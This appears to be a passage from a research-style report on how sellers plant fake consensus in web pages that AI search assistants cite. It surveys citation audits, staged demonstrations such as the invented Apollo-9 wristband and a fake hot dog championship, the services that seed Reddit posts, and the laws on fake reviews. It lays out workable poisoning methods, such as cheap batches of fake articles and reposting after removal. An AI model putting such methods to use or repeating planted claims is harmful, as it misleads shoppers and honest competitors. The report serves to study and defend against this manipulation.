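*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a more detailed prompt for having a language model judge whether the sources in an assistant's answer are independent. The model traces each source's support for the claim to its origin, the "evidence root", and groups sources that share a root. Signs of a shared root include near-identical wording, the same specific numbers or quotations, and references to the same press release.

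This procedure should work well on a citation chain like SearchGEO's, because the links are visible in the text. It protects much less when a seller writes three different pages that do not cite one another. Bara proved that the text alone cannot in general show whether such pages have a common origin.

With reliable records of origin, the three planted pages in the vote on the best air fryer would count as one, and the honest favourite would win by two votes to one. Unlike the agreement filter, this method would not delete a good product that only one owner had reviewed.

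In Bara's experiments, the formula that used the reports' origins was given complete and truthful records, which an assistant cannot expect from sellers. Bara points out that the records would not have to be public. For example, a review site might confirm that two reviews came from different purchases without naming the buyers, although the seller could still have refunded both.

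## Audits of the sources that deployed assistants cite

Outsiders can ask ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants questions and record which pages they cite. Such audits show how much an assistant relies on pages that anyone can edit, and therefore how much opportunity a seller would have to plant fake agreement.

### Citing pages that anyone can edit

Zhang and colleagues also gave two commercial research tools the 176 questions from their Reddit experiment. User-generated sites accounted for 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%) but only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4%). OpenAI's tool cited about four pages per report, compared with about 29 for Gemini, but at Gemini's rate it would still have cited about 90 user-generated pages.

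Reddit supplied 58% of Gemini's user-generated citations and YouTube 32%. Like the open-source agents, Gemini kept returning to the same pages, and it cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity 19 times. The researchers chose topics on which people consult forums, so the 12.1% is probably higher than it would be for questions in general. But they counted only eight large platforms, which leaves out smaller forums and most blogs.

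For ordinary shopping questions, the best evidence comes from the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who collected answers in September 2026. Magazines and review sites made up 57% of the sites that the consumer version of ChatGPT displayed and 45% of those that Gemini displayed. Google's AI Overviews drew on a wider mixture: 25% magazines and review sites, 22% user-generated sites, 18% retailers and 16% manufacturers. Reddit appeared in 35% of the AI Overviews that showed sources, compared with 8% of such answers from Gemini. (A language model sorted the sites into types, and the researchers checked only some of its decisions.)

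The same study casts doubt on many other audits, because most researchers use the versions that companies offer to software developers. Gemini's developer version was 29 percentage points more likely than its consumer version to display Reddit, and 44 points more likely to display YouTube. An audit of only the developer version would greatly overestimate how often Gemini shows these sites to shoppers.

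### How hard it is to alter a cited source

Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, sorted cited sources by how hard it is to publish on them, which they call the content-injection barrier. The barrier is low for social platforms and personal sites, medium for news media and companies, and high for universities and governments. They asked 280 questions about the policies of US and Japanese political parties, five times each, and counted the parties' own websites separately.

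Low-barrier sources made up 30.9% of Gemini's citations on US questions, the only case that matches the figure of about 30% in the paper's summary. On Japanese questions, their share was 19.9% for Gemini and 7.2% for OpenAI. On US questions, OpenAI's share was at most 7.9%, because other kinds of source made up the remaining 92.1%.

The group repeated the exercise in May 2026 with new questions. Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, report that low-barrier sources made up 12.9% of Gemini's citations on US questions and 17.2% on Japanese ones. For GPT-5, the share was at most 0.1% in both countries. Gemini had moved to a newer model since the first exercise, but the OpenAI model was GPT-5 both times, so the change in its share must come from the questions, the instructions or OpenAI's search system.

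GPT-5 mostly cited the parties themselves, which supplied 67% of its citations on US questions and 83% on Japanese ones. That is sensible when someone asks what a party's policy is. The equivalent for an air fryer would be the manufacturer's website, which strangers can't easily alter but which is unlikely to be neutral. The 2025 paper acknowledges that questions about products also need reviews by other people. The people who wrote it have an interest in the subject, since they are affiliated with QueryLift, a Tokyo company, and the paper discusses how organisations can get their own pages cited more often.

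### First place in Chinese search results

Luo and Chen collected 2,250 Chinese search results for FORGE. User-generated pages made up 23.2% of all results, but 52.4% of those ranked first, 25.3% of those ranked second and 23.6% of those ranked third. For 74% of the questions, at least one of the top three results was user-generated. These are minimum figures because Luo and Chen counted unclassified sites as commercial. If all those sites were user-generated, the share of first-ranked results would be 66.7%. Luo and Chen had also removed pages from video platforms.

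In FORGE, a single altered page also had the most effect in first place, but these are a search engine's results, not an assistant's citations. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that the pages assistants retrieve do not simply follow ordinary search rankings. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit of 55,393 Google searches in which nearly 30% of the sites cited by AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results shown alongside the overviews.

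### Independent media or the brand's own page

In *Generative Engine Optimization*, Chen and Chen (2025) asked Google and GPT-4o with search (a developer version of ChatGPT) to rank consumer products, using prompts such as "Rank the best smartphones from 1 to 10". They sorted the sites each returned into brands' own pages, social platforms and "earned" media, meaning independent publications and review or comparison sites. The table gives their US results.

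| Source type | Electronics: Google | Electronics: ChatGPT | Cars: Google | Cars: ChatGPT | Software: Google | Software: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent media | 52% | 92% | 45% | 82% | 45% | 73% |
| Brands' own sites | 33% | about 8% | 40% | 18% | 44% | 27% |
| Social platforms | 15% | almost none | 15% | none | 11% | under 1% |

Canadian results followed the same pattern. A preference for independent media should make a manufacturer's self-praise less effective, but it also gives the manufacturer a reason to pay for articles that look independent. The audit classified sources by website, so it could not distinguish a magazine's own test from an article that a seller had paid for.

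*Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 131,514 citations in answers that OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity systems gave about 66 brands in 12 European languages. About 17.6% led to sites associated with the brand in question. The share was 21% for Perplexity, 16% for OpenAI and 6% for Gemini.

Such counts are fragile, as the Gemini figure shows. Gemini's links pass through a Google address that hides the real site, so the original classification recognised only one of about 23,000 links as a company's website. After Żatuchin recovered the site names from another field, the number rose to 1,477. He also withdrew an earlier estimate that 14.3% of sources were brand-owned, because he could not reproduce it.

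### Reddit's rise and fall in ChatGPT

Most figures on how citations change over time come from firms that sell "visibility" services, which help companies appear in AI answers. These firms can afford to send hundreds of thousands of questions to assistants, but they publish the results partly to attract customers and seldom release enough detail for others to check them.

One such firm, BrightEdge, reports in *Reddit's breakout year in search* (2026) that Reddit's AI citations rose 84% between February and July 2026, and that Reddit overtook Wikipedia in ChatGPT in May. According to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*, the tracking firm Promptwatch found that Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations then fell by 86%, from an average of 3.83% between 18 July and 7 August to 0.52% between 14 and 17 August. Over the same period, Reddit citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and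 31% in its AI Mode.

Promptwatch warned that a fault in its data collection could be responsible for the fall in Reddit's share. That now looks unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026) reports almost the same fall, 88.9% between 9 and 16 August, based on 425,000 prompts in three markets. Reddit lost share in all ten industries that Brandlight measured.

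The cause of the fall in Reddit's share is unclear. On 8 August, the share of ChatGPT's background searches that were limited to a single website rose from 0.37% to 16.8%, but Search Engine Journal notes that the timing does not fully match Reddit's decline. The software developer Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, considers Promptwatch's data a credible hint of hidden design changes, although the data also serves as marketing. He looked for an instruction telling ChatGPT to avoid Reddit but found none. According to the marketing agency Something Inc., OpenAI told reporters that it sets no fixed level of visibility for any site and that ChatGPT still cites Reddit.

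ChatGPT still cited Reddit in some kinds of answers. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes an answer for which ChatGPT searched one Reddit community directly and took six of its eight citations from there.

An independent September audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT displayed TechRadar and Tom's Guide most often, while Reddit still led in AI Overviews. This is consistent with a lasting fall in how often ChatGPT displays Reddit, but the researchers had not asked the same questions before August, so they could not measure a change.

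Comments that a seller planted on Reddit in July would have lost most of their visibility in ChatGPT by mid-August, even if nobody had detected them, and so would honest owners' comments about their air fryers. Access to Reddit may change again. Southern (2026), in *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*, reported in October that the site would test requiring visitors to log in.

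### Why the percentages disagree

Estimates of Reddit's importance in ChatGPT vary widely, even for periods only weeks apart. Georiven's *Reddit's Industry Value in AI Search (GEO)* (2026) uses a dataset called GEOly. Figures from the marketing-software firm Semrush, which the agency Stan Ventures has summarised, show an earlier fall in Reddit's importance in September 2025.

| Data | Period | What it measures | Reddit |
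|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush | Early August 2025 | Share of ChatGPT answers | Nearly 60% |
| Semrush | Mid-September 2025 | Share of ChatGPT answers | About 10% |
| GEOly | 30 May to 12 June 2026 | Share of ChatGPT citations | 11.1% |
| Promptwatch | 18 July to 7 August 2026 | Share of ChatGPT citations | 3.8% |
| Promptwatch | 14 to 17 August 2026 | Share of ChatGPT citations | 0.5% |

Part of the difference comes from whether a study counts answers or citations. If every answer has ten citations and 40% of answers include one link to Reddit, Reddit appears in 40% of answers but receives only 4% of citations. The results also depend on which questions are asked. In Żatuchin's European data, Reddit received 619 citations, or about 0.5%, and Wikipedia received 5,800.

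A change in the questions can also look like a change in the assistant. *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*, by another marketing firm, Seer Interactive, reports that ChatGPT's citations of "best of" lists fell 30% between December 2025 and January 2026. When the firm kept the questions the same, these lists' share of citations fell only about a tenth, from 17.2% to 15.5%, then rose to 16.7% in early February.

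### What a list of citations leaves out

OpenAI Deep Research cited user-generated pages only three times, but it may have read many more Reddit threads, because assistants cite only a few of the pages that a search returns. In the open-source agents, Zhang and colleagues could see both the retrieved and the cited pages. The user-generated share was almost the same in both sets for Co-STORM and STORM, but for OmniThink it fell from 23.4% of retrieved pages to 18.9% of cited pages.

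In the 2025 audit by Mochizuki and colleagues, the answers tended to resemble the text of low-barrier sources less closely than that of other sources, so some of the low-barrier sources cited may have contributed little to the answers.

A single answer includes only some of the sources an assistant might show. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question three times, the average number of different sites rose from 2.65 after the first answer to 5.56 after the third. ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to the same question had no site in common in 77% of comparisons. A seller who wants to reach users of both would usually need to influence different pages for each assistant.

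None of these audits shows that anyone manipulated the cited pages. People can plant comments in a Reddit thread, but a cited thread may contain only honest ones, and moderators may have removed any that were planted. Articles that go through an editor aren't always independent either, as the paid articles on Chinese platforms showed. *User First Intelligence* cites an audit in which a detector classed about 16% of the sources cited by four assistants as AI-generated, but honest publishers use AI too.

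### What readers do with the answer

A summary can change what people want to buy even if every review it summarizes is genuine. Computer scientists at the University of California San Diego gave 70 people either original reviews of products such as headlamps, radios and headsets, or language models' summaries of those reviews. According to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*, 84% of those who read the summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals.

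The researchers had picked examples of extreme reframing, including negative reviews that a model had turned into positive ones, so the gap of 32 percentage points does not measure the effect of a typical summary. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way if the groups were equal in size and each person judged one product. The participants also stated only an intention and spent no money.

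The models also made milder changes, altering the framing or sentiment of the source text in 26% of summaries. They gave too much weight to the beginning of the text and often left out later criticism, so a review that starts by praising an air fryer's speed and ends by complaining about its peeling basket could be summarized as praise. The team tried 18 remedies on six models, and none worked consistently.

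Readers could catch such errors by opening the sources, but few seem to do so. Chen and Chen summarise a 2025 study by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which tracked real Google searches. When a search produced an AI summary, people clicked on a link 8% of the time and on a source inside the summary only about 1% of the time. Without a summary, they clicked on a link 15% of the time. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because they may have appeared mainly on questions that needed no further reading. The figures also cover searches of every kind, and someone about to spend $200 may check more carefully.

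No 2026 study seems to have measured how often shoppers open an assistant's citations. Reddit told Axios that language models account for little of its traffic. This fits the Pew results, but Reddit was playing down its loss of citations at the time.

Claims are also harder to check in some assistants than in others. In the September audit, about a fifth of ChatGPT's answers displayed no sources. The rest attached sources to the answer as a whole, so a reader who doubted one claim about an air fryer had to work out which page it came from. Gemini linked its sources to particular passages, but the linked passages made up only 39% of a typical answer.

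## Investigations, enforcement and legal rules

Audits can show which pages an assistant cites, but not whether anyone planted text in them. Three cases from 2026 provide more direct evidence. In two, someone planted false pages and watched assistants repeat their claims. In the third, the moderators of a Reddit forum concluded that companies were planting posts to sell their products.

### An invented wristband on Chinese television

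China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, airs an evening programme every 15 March exposing misconduct by businesses. CCTV's report on the 2026 programme, republished in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, describes how an industry insider bought a GEO program on a shopping site and used it to promote a fictitious fitness wristband, the Apollo-9. The wristband's invented features included "quantum entanglement" sensors.

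The program wrote more than ten articles and posted two of them on accounts the insider had prepared. Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9. The model repeated the invented features and said the wristband suited older people and health enthusiasts. Its source was one of the new articles.

Over three days, the insider published 11 articles. Eight posed as expert reviews, two as industry rankings and one as a customer's review. When the insider then asked models to recommend a smart health wristband, two placed the Apollo-9 near the top.

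The first question named the product, and only the insider had written about it, so the model had no other pages to compare. The second result is stronger because a shopper would ask that question and the Apollo-9 had to compete with real wristbands. But CCTV did not name the models or say how many others the insider tried, so the success rate is unknown.

China Media Project (2026), which studies Chinese media, notes that CCTV staged the demonstration. It argues that the demonstration was part of a coordinated official campaign that also uses "AI poisoning" to mean ideological threats to the Communist Party. CCTV therefore had a reason to pick a striking example, but what it showed is still plausible because controlled experiments with planted pages have produced similar results.

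The demonstration may have misled real shoppers. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that an unnamed chatbot recommended the Apollo-9 to people who asked about wristbands that week.

According to a personal web page by aritang, assistants now identify the Apollo-9 as the fake from the broadcast because news coverage has displaced the planted articles. Aritang also writes that a video maker used the same method the next day with another invented product, and the models were fooled again. If so, the publicity corrected answers about the Apollo-9 but did not stop the method from working.

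### A hot dog contest that never happened

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that named him the best hot dog eater among technology journalists. He wrote it in 20 minutes and cited a championship he had made up. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

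Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that almost nobody searches for the topic of Germain's page, so the page had hardly any competition. A fake list of the best air fryers would have to compete with hundreds of others.

When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a similar article that ranked herself first, an assistant still named Germain as the champion. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that his claim had become harder to displace because the BBC and several blogs had repeated it, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, the assistant treated several reports of one joke as evidence that it was true. Coverage reportedly had the opposite effect on the Apollo-9.

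Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Germain had also invented some traffic police famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, AI Overviews still described them as real.

These two tests show that a planted page can get into the answers of widely used assistants within hours. They don't establish how often this works, because each involved only a few questions and journalists are more likely to publish a trick that works than one that fails. Germain also found more serious examples that other people had planted, including reviews of a medical product that relied on a company's fake study.

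### Posts that moderators blamed on sellers

The moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell many of them for uses that regulators have not approved. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators said companies were covertly promoting these products there because AI search engines take answers from Reddit.

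A moderator later gave 404 Media an example. Someone asking for advice about cholesterol had posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. Once the thread had comments, the person added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking for it. The moderator, who believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments, eventually deleted the thread.

This case involves a real forum and a commercial motive, which the two journalistic tests lacked. But the claim about who wrote the post is based on the moderator's judgement, and 404 Media's account of the thread does not mention an assistant repeating the post. The ban also hurt honest users, since someone who had a bad reaction to a peptide could no longer start a thread to warn others.

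### The trade in planted posts

Some companies sell this kind of promotion openly. One Chinese provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a product into the top three on any AI platform. These are sales claims, and the provider admitted that it has to keep publishing because the assistants' systems change every week. Another provider described the aim as building a complete "chain of evidence", so that the sources a model compares agree with each other. SearchGEO tested essentially the same approach with its three agreeing pages.

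The service is cheap. China Media Project cites prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months. The head of the company behind the wristband software told CCTV that websites charge tens of yuan to publish an article, and that some publish hundreds a day. At 50 yuan each, the 11 wristband articles would have cost 550 yuan (about $80), roughly what a seller would lose on four refunded reviews of the $25 product in the earlier example. The company head also said that some clients pay to plant false criticism of competitors.

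Similar businesses operate on Reddit. 404 Media mentions RedRover, which advertises that it places brands there to change AI search results. In TNW's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*, Shanzila Ahmed of the agency ReachLLM says that clients' posts have appeared in ChatGPT within a day, although Reddit later removed some of them. Ahmed's solution is to keep publishing new ones. To use invented figures, if every post appears in ChatGPT after one day and Reddit removes it after ten, an agency that posts a replacement every ten days keeps its client visible 90% of the time.

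### Why removal counts do not measure fraud

Review sites and forums publish large figures for the content they stop.

| Site | Period | Amount stopped | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2024 | More than 275 million | Suspected fake reviews |
| Google Maps | 2024 | More than 240 million | Reviews that broke any of its policies |
| Trustpilot | 2024 | 4.5 million | Reviews it judged to be fake |
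| Reddit | First quarter of 2026 | 25,000 a day | "Spammy" posts and comments |

The figures are hard to compare because each company counts something different. Google's total includes genuine reviews that broke other rules, and much of Reddit's spam may be unrelated to AI assistants.

Even a perfectly defined count would not show how common fakes are. That also depends on the filter's precision and recall:

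share of submitted reviews that are fake = (share removed × precision) / recall.

Trustpilot removed about 7.4% of the reviews it received in 2024. The table shows how the conclusion changes with the share of fake reviews that Trustpilot caught, assuming that 95% of the removed reviews were fake.

| Fakes caught (recall) | Fakes among submitted reviews | Fakes among reviews left online |
|---|---|---|
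| 90% | 8% | 1% |
| 50% | 14% | 8% |
| 20% | 35% | 30% |

The same removal count could therefore come from a site with almost no fake reviews or from one where almost a third are fake. A rise in removals could likewise mean that fraud has increased or that the filter has improved. To estimate recall, a site would have to investigate a random sample of the reviews it left online, using its private records of accounts and payments.

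Reddit also says its improved systems cut users' exposure to spam by 20% in a year. Exposure is more informative than a count of posts, since a post that nobody sees does little harm. But Reddit can only measure exposure to spam it has recognised, and an assistant might read a post once and repeat it to thousands of people. Volunteer community moderators made more than half of Reddit's removals in the second half of 2025.

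CCTV's wristband reached an assistant in two hours, whereas Amazon took more than 100 days on average to delete the reviews that He and colleagues tracked. A review that counts as removed may already have influenced shoppers.

### Google's rule on manipulating AI answers

In May 2026, after the BBC's investigation, Google changed its spam policy. According to Search Engine Land, the old text defined spam as deceiving users or manipulating search systems into ranking content highly, and the new text adds attempts to manipulate AI responses in Google Search. Google says the change only clarifies rules it already enforced (Ticong, 2026, *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*).

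The policy lets Google lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results. It forbids several practices that could create fake agreement, such as mass-producing pages, spreading them over several sites to hide how many there are, and giving someone a product in exchange for an article with a link. It also forbids hidden text. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* adds that Google and Bing had already warned website owners in February against showing AI crawlers different pages from the ones visitors see.

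These penalties work best against a seller's own websites. Google can demote an air fryer maker's network of fake review sites, but demoting Reddit because of one planted comment would also bury thousands of honest threads. Under the policy, forums and comment sections do not by themselves break the rule against exploiting a host site's reputation. Google therefore has to detect the planted comment or rely on Reddit to delete it. The policy applies only to Google Search, so a page that Google penalises may still reach ChatGPT by another route.

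Outside the European Economic Area, Google may directly penalise paid articles on respected websites. Inside it, Google may instead rank these articles separately from the rest of the site, so that they no longer benefit from the site's reputation.

### Laws on fake reviews

The FTC's rule on reviews, which took effect in the United States in October 2024, defines a consumer review as an evaluation published on a site at least partly dedicated to collecting such reviews, so a covert recommendation in a Reddit thread may not qualify. But the rule also covers testimonials, which it defines as promotional messages that people are likely to take for a customer's opinion. Businesses may not write or sell a review or testimonial that misrepresents whether its supposed author exists or has used the product. This ban applies to an agency as well as the seller that hires it, although a seller is liable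 for buying fake reviews only if it knew or should have known they were fake.

In December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, noting that courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The letters were not findings that the companies had broken the rule. A one-in-a-thousand chance of paying the maximum penalty would add about $53 to the expected cost of a planted post, far more than it costs to publish one. If the chance is close to zero, the penalty adds very little to the expected cost.

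The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews since April 2025. It also bans offering to write or arrange them, so the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act against an agency without proving that a particular post appeared. The CMA can itself impose fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Before the new rules began, the CMA used older law to investigate Google and Amazon, and both promised in 2025 to do more against fake reviews. The promises cover reviews on their own sites, not what their assistants take from other websites.

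The Act goes further than the US rule by requiring anyone who publishes reviews, or information "derived from" or influenced by them, to take reasonable steps to keep out fakes. An assistant's statement that owners praise an air fryer seems to fit that description, although the Act does not mention assistants. Even if the Act does cover them, a company would have to take reasonable precautions, not guarantee that every answer is free of fakes.

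EU law has banned submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews and endorsements since May 2022. An older ban on falsely posing as a consumer covers a manufacturer's secret forum account, even if its posts don't count as reviews. A business that says its reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to check that they do. These rules cover commercial practices connected with promoting or selling products, so they apply more easily to a shop's own assistant than to one that sells nothing.

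China's competition law already banned businesses from making false claims about products, or from helping another business make them by organising fake reviews. Cheng (2026) reported in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that regulators warned about data poisoning after CCTV's broadcast. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026), the authorities, the China Advertising Association and platforms such as Xiaohongshu began work on standards and enforcement. Five months later, Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) still described the risk as growing sharply.

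The table applies the wording of these laws to a company that secretly pays for a forum post praising its air fryer.

| Law | The air fryer company | The agency | The assistant's provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review rule | Covered if it knew or should have known | Covered | Probably not covered, unless it sells the air fryer |
| UK Act | Covered | Covered, even for offering the service | Possibly covered |
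| EU consumer law | Covered | Covered when it acts for the company | Possibly covered if it helps to sell the product |
| Chinese competition law | Covered | Covered | Unclear |

The main obstacle to enforcement against the company and the agency it hired is proving their involvement. A planted post shows only a username, and the agency may be in another country. An investigator needs account records, invoices or an undercover purchase to connect the post with the people who paid for it.

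### Who is responsible for the answer

German courts have begun to decide when Google is responsible for its AI Overviews. In January 2026, AI Overviews falsely linked two publishers with companies accused of tricking people into subscriptions. The publishers complained on 2 February, but similar text still appeared on 10 February. On 28 May, the regional court LG München I (2026) prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Vetrugno (2026) observes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary. German courts had previously treated search engines as responsible for other people's content only after someone notified them of an obvious violation.

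PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's three reasons for treating the overviews as Google's own statements. The overviews used their own words and structure, they made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources, and the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue for those claims. The court gave the most weight to the claims' absence from the sources. It also rejected the argument that users know they should check the links, because casual readers may accept a self-contained answer without checking it.

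The first reason would also apply to an assistant that repeats a planted post. The other two would be much weaker, because the false claim would appear in the source and the victim could in principle sue whoever planted it. The court said Google could have checked the overview against its sources, but an answer based on a planted post would pass that check.

Google said that it would appeal and that the decision was not yet final, as Security Management reported.

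Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached a different result in a case that seems closer to product recommendation. A perfume company objected that when users asked for "fragrance twins", Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode listed cheap imitations of its perfumes and linked to their sellers. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the company's claims under trademark and competition law. On the trademark claim, it found that Google neither controlled the text nor made it look like part of Google's own advertising.

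The two decisions disagree about how far Google controls what its AI writes, but they are less contradictory than The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* suggests. Under trademark law, the question is whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication, which is different from whether it made a false statement. The Berlin overviews also summarised comparisons that the linked websites really contained, much as an assistant does when it recommends an air fryer because three planted pages praise it.

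In September 2025, before the Munich decision, a Frankfurt court similarly accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed the case because it found that the overview was not false.

Fake criticism is therefore easier to challenge than fake praise. If an assistant wrongly calls an air fryer a fire hazard, the manufacturer suffers a harm much like the publishers'. If it praises a bad air fryer, this harms shoppers and honest competitors, and "the best air fryer" is an opinion. They have one possible argument, because the Munich judgment held that an opinion can lose its legal protection if it rests on an invented fact. An assistant that calls an air fryer the best because "owners consistently praise it" makes a factual claim about owners, and a court could ask whether those owners exist.
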